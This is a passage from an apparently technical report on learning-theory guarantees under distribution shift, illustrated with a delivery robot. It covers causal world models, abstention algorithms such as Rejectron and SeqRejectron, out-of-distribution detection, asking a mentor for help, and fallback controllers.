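4. Suppose it changes at q = 2/3. The two routes are equally good there, so 2/3 × a + 1/3 × 6 = 0, where a is the street's average advantage when the council closes the barrier. This gives a = −3.
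5. If the street is then crowded with probability c, its advantage is 10(1 − c) − 4. Setting this equal to −3 gives c = 0.9.

We have now worked out how often closing the barrier fills the street, without observing the street. Repeating the procedure with the barrier forced open would give 0.1. The two answers differ, so the barrier influences the crowd and this is world A. In world B, both answers would be 0.5. For larger problems, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the reward, then moves to their causes, and so on.

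If the agent is imperfect, its choices only narrow c to a range. If the robot's regret may be as high as 0.5, its choice can change anywhere between q = 0.61 and q = 0.72, which puts c between 0.83 and 0.98. A regret of at most 0.05 puts c between 0.89 and 0.91.

Theorem 3 goes in the other direction, from the error in an estimate to a limit on regret. If the robot's estimate of c is off by 0.05, it misjudges the street's earnings by 0.5. It then picks the worse route only when the two routes' earnings differ by less than 0.5, so its regret cannot exceed 0.5.

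The theorems imply that a policy with low enough regret under all these shifts would reveal whether the barrier draws the crowd. The training data do not contain this information, so no algorithm can learn such a policy from them. The robot's makers need other evidence, which they could get by closing the barrier for a few days and watching the street. Richens and Everitt point out that unlabelled data from changed conditions can sometimes be enough. For example, if a festival fills the street and the barrier then closes more often, crowds must influence the barrier.

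### How far the causal theorems reach

Theorems 1 and 2 cover only decisions that do not change the environment in ways that affect the reward. Sorting photographs is one example, and choosing a route is another if the robot's presence affects neither the barrier nor the crowd. The theorems do not cover most robot control, because each movement changes what comes next. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions affect their environment, again by consulting optimal policies.

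The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced problems. Suppose wind makes delivery times more variable but leaves their average unchanged. A robot that maximises its average reward then has no reason to respond to the wind, so we can't learn anything about the wind from the robot's choices. If someone drew the probabilities and rewards at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of such an exact balance would be zero. Near-balances are more common, and an agent with some regret can fail to respond to those too.

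The most demanding condition is the range of shifts the agent must handle. Mixtures of local interventions can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables, and no robot performs well under every such distribution. Richens and Everitt expect, but have not proved, that agents robust to fewer shifts still reveal part of the causal model. A robot arm that copes with dim light and a tilted camera therefore may not have learned what causes what.

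Theorem 3 has limits as a way to make agents robust, because it assumes that the agent knows what has changed. In world B, a robot that has a perfect causal model but hasn't heard of the council's decision will see a closed barrier, infer a crowd and take the detour, losing 1 per trip on average. The model must also contain every relevant variable. The blue lights are a new kind of signal, which adds a variable instead of changing an existing one, so a causal model of the city from before they appeared doesn't help the robot read them.

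### New goals and new environments

A later paper asks what an agent must know to pursue many goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider goals that consist of up to n steps in a given order, and agents whose chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent sees the whole state, there are finitely many states, and each can be reached from every other. From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate the probability P of any transition between states with an error of at most

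√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. For example, the robot might succeed if its wheels slip at most 30 times in 100 attempts at a kerb, or if they slip more than 30 times. The option it pursues shows which is more likely, and varying the number 30 narrows down the probability of slipping.

With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. The bound is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. For P = 0.01 and 101 steps, the permitted error is about 0.015, so an agent could meet the requirement while treating a 1-in-100 event as impossible. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not know any of the probabilities. Richens and colleagues construct one that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are, so no one can infer them from its choices.

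Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent can plan for any goal using only the transition probabilities, but these do not specify how variables within the same state influence one another, as the barrier and the crowd do. An agent could therefore achieve every goal in the city as it is and still choose the wrong route after the council's decision. Tests that give an agent many tasks in a fixed environment do not measure whether it can cope with such a change.

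The paper's experiments also show that a policy can contain nearly all the relevant knowledge about its environment and still have no worst-case guarantee. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every length of training and every goal length they tried, the agents failed completely at some goals. Yet the transition probabilities recovered from the agents' choices were accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly as 1/√n, as the bound does.

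### Are real shifts so hostile?

In the two-world argument, an adversary chooses what a blue light means, but city engineers choose signals that people will understand. Real changes often follow regular patterns, and learned policies can exploit these patterns without proof that the patterns will hold. Richens and Everitt accept that deep learning has many built-in preferences for some rules over others, and that these may be enough for low regret in many practical settings without causal knowledge. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) adds that a guarantee may depend on a model of attack that natural shifts need not fit.

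One proposed regularity is that a real shift changes only a few causal mechanisms. Suppose that in world A the council closes the barrier on 90% of days instead of 50%. A model that stores how often the barrier is closed, and how likely a crowd is when it is open and when it is closed, has to relearn only the first number. A model that instead stores how often there is a crowd, and how likely the barrier is to be closed on crowded days and on clear days, has to relearn all three: the share of crowded days rises from 50% to 82%, the chance that the barrier is closed on a crowded day rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance that it is closed on a clear day rises from 10% to 50%.

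*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) shows that the causal model adapts much faster when the shift affects the cause. This result concerns learning speed after the shift, so it guarantees little about performance before the model has adapted. The paper also doesn't measure how many real shifts leave most mechanisms unchanged.

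The measurements earlier in the report give the optimists some support. Image models that were more accurate before a shift were usually more accurate after it, and several robot policies performed almost as well under new lighting. But harmful surprises also occurred without an adversary. Reversing the order in which tools depend on each other cut two language-model agents' accuracy by more than half. The agents could have avoided this failure, because the new order was in the tools' descriptions. Many of the measured declines were similarly avoidable, and the two-world argument gives no reason to doubt that better training could reduce them.

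We can add regularity to the argument as a probability. If blue means "cross" in 99% of cities, a robot that crosses on blue will be wrong in 1% of them. This is far better than a coin toss, but data from a city without blue lights contain no evidence for the 99%, so that figure must come from another source.

The makers could check 299 cities drawn at random from a list of all those with blue lights. If the light means "cross" in every one, they can be 95% confident that it means something else in at most 1% of the cities on the list. This is the same kind of certificate that Schnitzer and colleagues compute for new tasks from a familiar source, and it has the same limit. It covers another city drawn from the list, but not a city that installs its first blue lights next year.

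## Can a policy recognise unfamiliar situations and stop?

In the two-world argument, the robot had to choose between crossing and waiting at a blue light. If it can also abstain, by stopping or calling its operator, it can avoid misreading the light in either world. But a robot that always abstained would avoid errors without ever delivering a parcel, so a useful guarantee limits both the errors a policy makes when it acts in new conditions and how often it abstains in familiar ones.

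Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, stated this promise for rules that give yes-or-no answers. If P is the training distribution and Q is the new one, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

refusals under P + errors under Q ≤ ε

The error rate here is the share of all new cases in which the rule acts and is wrong. If ε is 1% and the rule refuses 99% of new cases, it could be wrong every time it acts and still meet the guarantee.

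The promise puts no fixed limit on refusals in the new conditions, since these may contain nothing familiar. But refusals can rise only as fast as the shift:

refusals under Q ≤ refusals under P + total variation distance

If the delivery robot refuses 1% of the time in summer and October is at a distance of 0.35 from summer, it refuses at most 36% of the time in October. This is graceful degradation in the proportional sense, applied to refusals instead of failures. When only the mix of conditions changes, a tighter bound is available: if no situation is more than Λ times as common as in training, the refusal rate grows by at most a factor of Λ. Wet deliveries rose from 5% to 40% of the total, a factor of eight, so the robot would refuse at most 8% of the time.

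### Refusing where the rules disagree

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, needs training examples with the right answers and examples from the new conditions without them. It has four steps:

1. Fit a base rule to the training examples.
2. Among all the other rules that fit those examples, find the one that disagrees with the base rule on the largest share of the new examples.
3. If that share is above ε, refuse every situation in which the two disagree, and return to step 2 with the new examples that remain.
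4. Otherwise, stop searching and use the base rule wherever it has not been ruled out.

Suppose the robot has to decide whether to slow down for a corner. In training, every corner was dry and full speed was always right. In January, 30% of corners are icy and 0.5% are cobbled, neither of which the robot has met before. Three rules fit the training data:

- Rule A: take every corner at full speed.
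- Rule B: take every corner at full speed unless it is icy.
- Rule C: take every corner at full speed unless it is cobbled.

With A as the base rule and ε at 1%, Rejectron finds that B disagrees with A at 30% of January's corners, so it refuses all icy corners. C then disagrees at only 0.5%, so the search ends. The robot takes dry and cobbled corners at full speed and stops at icy ones. If B is the true rule, the refusals prevented errors at 30% of corners. If A is true, they were unnecessary, but no one could have known that from the data. If C is true, the robot errs at 0.5% of corners, within the permitted 1%.

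The errors are limited because the true rule also fits the training data, so it is one of the candidates. If the base rule disagreed with it on more than a fraction ε of the remaining new examples, the search would have continued. Each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the new examples, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Refusals in familiar conditions are also limited. Every candidate agrees with the base rule on all the training examples, so Rejectron refuses none of them. A region defined by so few rules is unlikely to cover much of the training distribution yet contain none of the training examples.

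Looking unfamiliar isn't enough to cause a refusal. If the city repaints its benches and none of the candidate rules depends on benches, the robot carries on. With a very flexible set of rules, however, some candidate will disagree with the base rule almost anywhere the training data are thin. The guarantee then takes far more data. For rules of VC dimension d and n examples from each set of conditions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that refusals in familiar conditions are at most

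√(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and errors in new conditions are at most twice that. With d = 10 and a million examples of each kind, the limits are 3.4% and 6.8% at 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, they are 29% and 57%. Ordinary learning without a shift needs about twice as many examples to halve its error, but this guarantee needs about four times as many. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, even with unlimited unlabelled examples from the new conditions.

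The guarantee assumes that the right answer to each situation stays the same. It does not protect the robot from the wet leaves that look like summer shade, because every rule that fits the summer data classifies such patches as safe, so the robot drives on. Noise in the answers also limits what can be guaranteed. If the best rule is wrong 2% of the time in both conditions, no method can guarantee that errors and refusals both stay below 5%.

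### Why the new examples have to come first

A refusal rule that uses only the training data can work well on natural shifts. Goldwasser and colleagues trained one such method, SelectiveNet, on handwritten examples of eight lower-case letters, then tested it on a set in which half the letters were capitals. It refused 46% of the test set, mostly capitals, and misclassified only 0.81%.

A method that fixed its refusals in advance failed when an adversary found letters that a trained classifier misread and filled half the test set with near-copies of them, so that an error that was rare in training became common in use. Each copy differed from the original in one pixel, by at most 4 steps out of 256. No method that fixes its refusals in advance can rule this out, because the adversary needs only one accepted mistake to copy. A method that examines the new examples can detect the cluster of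 near-copies. In the same tests, a simplified version of Goldwasser and colleagues' approach trained a classifier to tell old letters from new ones and refused those that looked new. It had low error and refused few ordinary letters.

The simplified version skips much of the full algorithm's search, which can be very slow. Finding the best-fitting rule is computationally hard even for some simple kinds of rule.

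### Accepting or rejecting a whole season

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) made the computation easier by asking for a single decision about the new distribution as a whole. The learner either accepts the distribution and supplies a rule for it, or rejects it entirely. If it accepts, the rule's error on the new distribution is at most ε, with high probability. If the new distribution is the same as the training one, the learner must accept with high probability.

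One of their tests compares the average of each measurement in the training data and the new data, along with the averages of their squares and products, and so on up to a chosen power. When these averages match, any polynomial of low enough degree has about the same average squared error on both sets. If such polynomials closely approximate a rule, its accuracy will therefore carry over to the new data. Another test uses the training data to narrow down the true rule as far as possible, then checks that few of the new examples fall where the rule's answer is still uncertain.

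These tests can reject a season because of a trivial change. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that accepts shifts up to a size proportional to ε, measured by total variation distance. The test searches for regions that contain far more of the new data than the training distribution would put there, and removes the points in them as outliers. The moments of the remaining data then only have to stay below a multiple of the training moments, rather than match them. Accepting a small shift is reasonable because a total variation distance of 0.1% can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the error.

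The table applies the three methods to the icy corners, with a permitted error of 1% and a tolerance of at least 0.1%.

| Icy corners | Rejectron | Original test of the whole distribution | Tolerant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Acts almost everywhere | Accepts | Accepts |
| 0.1% | Acts almost everywhere | May reject the whole season | Accepts |
| 30% | Refuses icy corners | Rejects the whole season | Rejects the whole season |

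If the test rejects the season, the operator keeps the robot indoors in January even though 70% of the corners are dry. But the test can be fast for some kinds of rule where Rejectron's search is slow. This speed depends on knowing the shape of the training distribution, and most of the results assume that it is Gaussian or uniform over lists of yes-or-no values, which doesn't hold for camera images. Klivans and colleagues also prove that for some kinds of rule, testing for a shift takes exponentially longer than learning when there is no shift.

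### Stopping partway through an episode

A delivery involves thousands of decisions like the one at the corner, and the robot can stop at any of them. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this case with an algorithm called SeqRejectron. The learner has recordings of the same expert in the training environment and in the new one, but only the training recordings include the expert's actions. The others show just the situations the expert passed through, like dashcam footage without a record of the steering. The dynamics and starting conditions of the two environments may differ in any way, but nothing else may differ.

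For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, SeqRejectron works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions in training.
2. Choose one of these as the base policy.
3. Use the unlabelled runs from the new environment to choose a small set of the others as validators.
4. Run the base policy, and before each action compare it with what the validators would do. Stop at the first disagreement.

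The robot's makers could record a person's steering in summer and film the same person driving the route in January. On dry stretches, the base policy and the validators would choose the same actions. At the first icy corner, at least one validator would slow down where the base policy would not, and the robot would stop.

The guarantee is that the policy seldom stops in the training environment and that, in the new environment, its cost before stopping is at most slightly higher than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule. Until the base policy departs from the expert, both take the same actions, so they reach the same situations with the same probabilities and have the same cost. The policy's cost can exceed the expert's only in runs where it departs from the expert before any validator triggers a stop.

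### Why a few validators are enough

Using every remaining candidate as a validator would catch every departure from the expert, but the robot would hardly move. In a large set of candidates, at least one will disagree with the robot's action in almost any situation that the recordings missed. The validators therefore have to be few but still catch departures from the expert, even though nobody knows which candidate is the expert.

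In the first case, an opponent draws a competitor at random from the candidates, with probabilities the designer knows, and the designer draws K validators with the same probabilities. On any January run, each of these K + 1 policies may at some point disagree with the base policy. Because the draws are exchangeable, the competitor is no more likely than any validator to be the first to disagree. The chance that it disagrees strictly before all the validators is at most 1/(K + 1), which is 5% with 19 validators.

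In reality, the designer does not know the opponent's probabilities. But this is a zero-sum game, so by the minimax theorem the designer can do just as well by committing first to a random choice of validators. Some way of choosing K validators at random therefore misses, on average, at most 1/(K + 1) of the January runs against every candidate, including the expert. The number of validators needed depends only on the permitted share of misses, not on the length of the runs or the number of candidates. To guard against an unlucky draw, SeqRejectron draws several such sets and uses them all.

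This argument also avoids a data requirement that grows with the square of the horizon. Applying Rejectron separately at each of H steps would require the permitted error at each step to be H times smaller. Because the data requirement grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, the learner would need H² times as many runs, or a million times as many for 1,000 decisions. SeqRejectron instead evaluates each run as a whole, by whether a departure came before the first objection, so a run counts once however long it is. As in Foster and colleagues' result on behaviour cloning, the horizon matters only if longer episodes raise the largest possible total cost or enlarge the set of candidate policies.

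Goel and colleagues' theorem still needs a lot of data. With a million candidate policies and a million runs from each environment, it can guarantee at 95% confidence that the policy stops in at most 2% of training runs and that its extra cost in the new environment is at most 7% of the largest possible total. Without a shift, 1,000 demonstrations were enough to choose, from a million candidates, a policy that makes errors in at most 1.7% of rollouts.

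### When the expert acts at random

If the expert's actions vary by chance, a disagreement at one step means little. One candidate may turn left with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.6, and neither is clearly wrong. The version of SeqRejectron for such experts adds up a measure of difference over the run, the squared Hellinger distance:

d² = 1 − the sum over all actions of √(p × q)

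Here p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to the same action. The distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no action in common. If one policy gives an action a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.6, the distance is about 0.005. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot would stop after 99 such steps, or after a single step where the policies have no action in common.

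Random experts also require more data. With a fixed number of candidate policies, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many labelled runs when the expert is deterministic. Goel and colleagues prove that with a random expert it takes at least eight times as many in the worst case, even if each episode has a single decision and the learner knows both distributions of situations exactly. This lower bound applies to learners whose base policy is one of the candidates. Goel and colleagues' algorithm may need 32 times as many runs, and nobody knows how much of this gap a better method could close.

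### What SeqRejectron needs and leaves out

The largest requirement is data collected in advance. Someone has to complete the route many times in January before the robot goes out. This suits a company moving into a new city where people already drive, but it gives no protection against conditions nobody has recorded, such as black ice.

The expert should also be among the candidates, or close to one of them. If the best candidate departs from the expert in 1% of runs, the bound contains a term that grows with the square root of 1%, which is 10%. Policies that output steering angles would also need a measure of difference that ignores tiny deviations, because two such policies will almost never agree exactly.

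The main guarantee adds no penalty for stopping, so a robot that halts on a tram crossing has the same regret as one that halts on a wide pavement. In a stricter version, the expert takes over when the policy stops, and all penalties count until the end of the run. This rules out policies that often stop only after creating a situation the expert can't repair, but it assumes that the expert can take over immediately. Neither version sets a fixed limit on how often the policy stops in the new environment.

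Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated moon lander, using 30 labelled runs without wind and 30 unlabelled runs with wind and a stronger initial push. The provable method of choosing validators was too slow, so they used a heuristic to choose three. With a suitable threshold, the lander almost never handed over control in the original conditions but often did in the wind, and it performed better after handover than the base policy did alone. The researchers chose this threshold from a range they had tested in both environments, so an operator who had not yet seen any landings in the wind would have less information for choosing one.

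### Detection without data from the new conditions

Most robots have no data from future conditions, so they can only compare what they observe with their training data. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when a detector trained only on familiar examples can perform nearly as well as the best possible one, whatever the unfamiliar examples are.

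Fang and colleagues prove that learning to detect unfamiliar situations is impossible in general if they can overlap with familiar ones, and can be impossible even if they never do. For detectors based on ordinary fully connected neural networks, with no overlap, learning is possible exactly when the number of distinct inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a black-and-white image of just 25 by 19 pixels has 2^475 possible versions, so the theorem provides little practical reassurance. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

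Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more favourable results by relaxing the definition of learning. Earlier work mostly required one sample size that is enough for every distribution under consideration. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider learners that keep collecting examples until they have enough for the particular distribution. The table shows what is possible under different assumptions.

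| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar situations | Can a detector learn eventually? | Can one sample size always be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar ones lie in a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and the probability density of one group varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar ones lie in a region of limited size |
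| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | No, with two or more measurements | No |
| As above, and the familiar situations have a probability density | Yes | No |

The first assumption is too weak. Suppose a robot that measures the pavement's grip has recorded friction coefficients of 0.61 and 0.65. Every value between them may be familiar, or the training distribution may contain only a few exact values, which don't include 0.63. Any finite set of recordings fits both possibilities, so a detector that classifies 0.63 correctly in one case will misclassify it in the other.

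The problem disappears if unfamiliar friction coefficients always differ from familiar ones by more than a fixed distance, such as 0.2. The detector can then accept any value within 0.2 of a recorded one. It will never accept an unfamiliar value, and with enough recordings it will accept nearly all familiar ones. A robot trained on dry ground, with values from 0.6 to 0.8, would stop on black ice at 0.1 but not on wet leaves at 0.5, which violate the assumption because they are only 0.1 below the familiar range.

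The method needs many more recordings as measurements are added. Suppose familiar situations are spread evenly over 20 measurements that each run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two situations is their largest difference in any one measurement. If a recording covers every situation within a distance of 0.2, it covers at most one part in 90 million of the possibilities, so covering even half of them takes at least 45 million recordings. Real data are usually much less spread out. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real distributions and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind, but they leave testing this explanation to future work.

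### An abstention rule outside its calibrated range

A robot can also learn to predict bad outcomes directly, instead of judging how unfamiliar a situation is. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA-OFT. At each decision, the system made eight versions of the policy's planned movement by adding random noise, and a scoring function picked the best. This does not help if all eight are unsafe. A movement counted as unsafe mainly when its contact force exceeded a limit based on expert demonstrations of the same task. Without abstention, 8.6% of executed movements were unsafe.

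They trained a small network to predict violations from the camera images, the task and the planned movement. They used a conformal threshold on its score to decide whether the robot acted, aiming for at most 5% unsafe movements. The noise level during calibration ranged from 0.02 to 0.20. The table gives results in percent over repeated random splits of the data into training, calibration and test sets.

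| Test conditions | Unsafe among executed movements (median) | Divisions that met the 5% limit | Movements executed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 2.7 | 86 | 78 |
| Higher temperature setting | 4.1 | 81 | 71 |
| Objects absent from calibration | 3.8 | 78 | 69 |
| Different task suite | 4.4 | 79 | 72 |
| Noise of 0.25 | 8.7 | 34 | 84 |

The paper reports that the rule stayed within its limit under four shifts, but its results show this for only three shifts and the unchanged conditions. Even under those three shifts, only the median result stayed within the limit, and about a fifth of the divisions exceeded it under each shift. The guarantee is also slightly weaker than the theorem states. The threshold limits unsafe executed movements as a share of all decisions, so if the robot acts on 78% of decisions, a 5% limit allows up to 6.4% of executed movements to be unsafe.

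Outside the calibrated range, the median violation rate rose gradually, from 4.4% at a noise level of 0.20 to 5.4% at 0.21, 6.3% at 0.22 and 11.2% at 0.30. The rule did not detect this. The robot should have abstained more often, but it abstained least at a noise level of 0.25, where it executed 84% of movements, the highest share in the table.

Disagreement among the eight versions would also have been a poor warning, because it had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of added noise and almost none with violations. The eight versions were noisy copies of one policy's output, whereas Rejectron's disagreements are informative because they come from different rules that all fit the training data. When Singh and colleagues instead drew the versions from the policy's own probabilities, disagreement carried some information about safety, though less than the trained predictor did.

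The predictor transferred poorly to new tasks. When it was trained on seven of the ten tasks and tested on the other three, which were among the hardest, the median violation rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%. Recalibrating it would require labelled outcomes from each new task, including outcomes of some unsafe movements. All the tests took place in simulation, where unsafe movements cause no physical damage.

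## What can a policy safely do when it does not know what to do?

A robot that recognises an unfamiliar situation still has to choose what to do next. Even standing still can be harmful, and sometimes every available action could have permanent consequences.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice between two untried actions. One leads permanently to Heaven, where the agent earns a high reward at every later step, and the other leads permanently to Hell, where it earns a low one. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a building site with two ramps, one leading to the next street and the other into a pit too steep to climb out of. As in the two-world argument, it cannot tell from its training which is which. It can pick a ramp at random, with an even chance of losing every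 future delivery, or never try anything new, which keeps it out of the pit but also means it never reaches the next street.

Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error. Some theorems assume that the agent periodically restarts from its starting point, and others that it can reach every state from every other. Another approach compares the agent only with the best it could still do after its earlier errors. By that measure, an agent trapped in a permanently bad state performs perfectly, because no action there would do better.

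### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. An agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor is in Heaven therefore accumulates regret at every remaining step. The mentor need not be perfect, because the agent only has to do about as well as the mentor.

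An agent that asked every time would be safe but would never become independent. To ask less, it has to reuse old advice, although it may never meet exactly the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalisation. If the agent is in state s and takes the action that the mentor would choose in state s′, then

total variation distance from the outcome of the mentor's action for s ≤ L × distance between s and s′

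where "outcome" means the probabilities of the next state. Suppose the mentor drove a corner at full speed when the friction coefficient was 0.70. If L is 2, doing the same at 0.65 changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most 0.10. The assumption fails for a robot that compares corners by air temperature, because 1 °C and −1 °C are close together but water freezes between them. A better description of the situation would place those two corners far apart.

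The agent's algorithm has four steps:

1. Work out what an ordinary learning algorithm would do in the current situation.
2. Find the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If it is further away than a threshold ε, ask the mentor, follow the advice and store it.
4. Otherwise, take the action. Occasionally ask anyway, at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

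For T decisions in situations described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions both grow at most roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The exponent is below 1, so average regret and the rate of questions both approach zero. It comes from the following calculation:

- The agent asks about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions. The learning algorithm then makes at most about T^(1/(2n+2)) errors.
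- When the agent acts without asking, the mentor has chosen the same action within a distance of ε, so an error changes what happens next with a probability of at most Lε. With ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), these probabilities add up to about L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) over all the errors.
- Each such change can cost up to T, the reward for the whole run. Multiplying by T gives the exponent in the theorem.
- Questions about unfamiliar situations number at most about 1/εⁿ, which is T^(n/(n+1)) and grows more slowly than the number of random questions.

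The second step limits the total probability of going permanently wrong, not just the average per decision, and this total shrinks as T grows. But it shrinks extremely slowly when n is large, because halving T^(−1/(2n+2)) takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps.

| Numbers describing a situation | Growth of regret and questions | Steps needed to halve the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 16 times as many |
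| 2 | T^(5/6) | 64 times as many |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 4,096 times as many |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 4.2 million times as many |

If a robot with ten measurements were asking questions at some rate after an hour, the theorem would guarantee half that rate only after about 480 years. The bound on regret is worse because it also contains a factor that grows with the logarithm of T. With ten measurements, this factor can make the bound on average regret rise for the first 3.6 billion steps, or 11 years at ten decisions a second, before it falls.

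These are upper limits, and a real agent might learn much faster. The slow rate also isn't specific to permanent errors. Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier bound for agents that can recover from every error has the same exponent. They suggest starting with a set of recorded advice, so that the agent doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

The theorem also needs the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) had already shown that without such a limit, any agent in the worst case either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never causes one and advice carries over to similar situations. The agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which is as hard as detecting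 unfamiliar situations perfectly. The mentor has to answer before the agent acts, which rules out a human mentor for a drone that has a fraction of a second to avoid a tree.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

When no one can answer in time, a monitor can hand control to an automatic fallback. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone observe that a badly chosen fallback creates new dangers. For example, a delivery drone that loses its view of obstacles could land at once, but it might be above a busy road.

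Their method relies on a recovery region, a set of states that a simple controller can keep the system in without the failed sensor, whatever disturbances occur within stated limits. For the drone, the region could consist of all states in which it has landed in a field, and the simple controller keeps the motors off. The remaining problem is to get there. Model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead and replans after each one, solves it as follows:

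1. Make two plans. One pursues the goal using the camera. The other reaches the recovery region within a fixed number of steps, using only the sensors that stay reliable.
2. Require both plans to begin with the same action, and carry out that action.
3. If the monitor raises no alarm, replan from the new position.
4. If it does, follow the rest of the last escape plan, then switch to the simple controller.

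The drone always has an escape route because each step towards the goal is also the first step of an escape plan. In a simulated road crossing, the drone slowed down and stayed within reach of the near side until the far side was guaranteed to be within reach. A version that planned its landing only after losing its vision came down in the road.

If the monitor catches every perception failure in time, the system never leaves its safety limits. No monitor is that good, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate one with a form of conformal prediction and prove that

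probability of staying within the limits ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(m + 1) − TV

Here δ is the chosen risk and m is the number of calibration runs in which perception failed. TV is the total variation distance between what the system records at those failures and what it records at failures in use. With δ = 0.05 and 99 recorded failures, the guarantee is 94% if the failures in use are of the same kind. A distance of 0.35 reduces it to 59%, and an entirely new kind of failure can make it vacuous. The fallback can handle a perception error of any size, but the guarantee still depends on the monitor having been calibrated on similar failures.

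Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simulated aircraft that taxied along a runway using a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. Rain, snow or darkness could set in during a run, and the fallback was to brake. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. With a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where it braked, it would have left the runway if it had not. The calibration and test runs drew their weather from the same distribution, so the result supports the guarantee for known kinds of bad weather. The method gave the aircraft no way to resume once it had stopped.

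### What other fallbacks assume

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, use a fallback that can finish the task by itself. It may be slow, but it must provably reach the goal and stay there with at least a stated probability from every starting state. Their CALF-Wrapper adds a learned policy to save time. The learned policy comes with an estimate of how much reward will follow from each state, and it acts when this estimate beats the previous record by a fixed amount. It also acts at random moments, with a probability that shrinks over time. The fallback acts at all other steps.

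The fallback's guarantee still holds because the learned policy eventually loses control permanently. If the estimates run from −100 to 0 and each new record must be at least 0.1 higher, there can be at most 1,000 records. If the random probability starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per step, it adds 100 steps under the learned policy on average. After the learned policy's last step, the fallback acts alone and reaches the goal from wherever it is. This result holds even if the estimates are badly wrong, as long as they have an upper limit.

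This argument rules out Hell by assuming that the fallback succeeds from every state and can therefore undo anything the learned policy did. Malaniya and colleagues also state that their method does not prevent violations of safety limits, so the robot could hit a pedestrian and still complete its delivery as guaranteed. A proof that the fallback works on dry ground would also have to be redone for ice.

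A guarantee that covers only a long-run average can rely on a weaker assumption about the fallback policy. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, simulated a car that switches from a fast policy to a cautious fallback when it can't predict the distance to other vehicles well enough. The car adds a margin to each prediction, widens the margin after an error and narrows it slightly after a success. The fallback only has to be "eventually safe", meaning that the error rate drops below the target if the margin stays wide for long enough.

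Over any W predictions, the share of errors then exceeds the target by at most (B + η)/(ηW), where B is the largest possible error and η sets the size of the adjustments. If η is a tenth of B and the target is 10%, at most 21% of 100 predictions can be wrong, or 11.1% of 1,000. This bound holds however conditions change, but it applies to wrong predictions, not collisions, and the errors may all occur just after a change.

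Huang and colleagues trained the car's policies at 20 to 30 metres a second, then raised the top speed. A run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds.

| Permitted speed (m/s) | Fast policy: average run | Switching policy: average run |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 33.6 s | 38.7 s |
| 20–40 | 19.4 s | 37.8 s |
| 20–50 | 13.3 s | 34.9 s |

Switching to the cautious policy made the decline much gentler, but it held the average speed to about 24 or 25 metres a second and didn't eliminate collisions. The cautious policy was itself learned, and it could not stop because the car's minimum speed was 20 metres a second.

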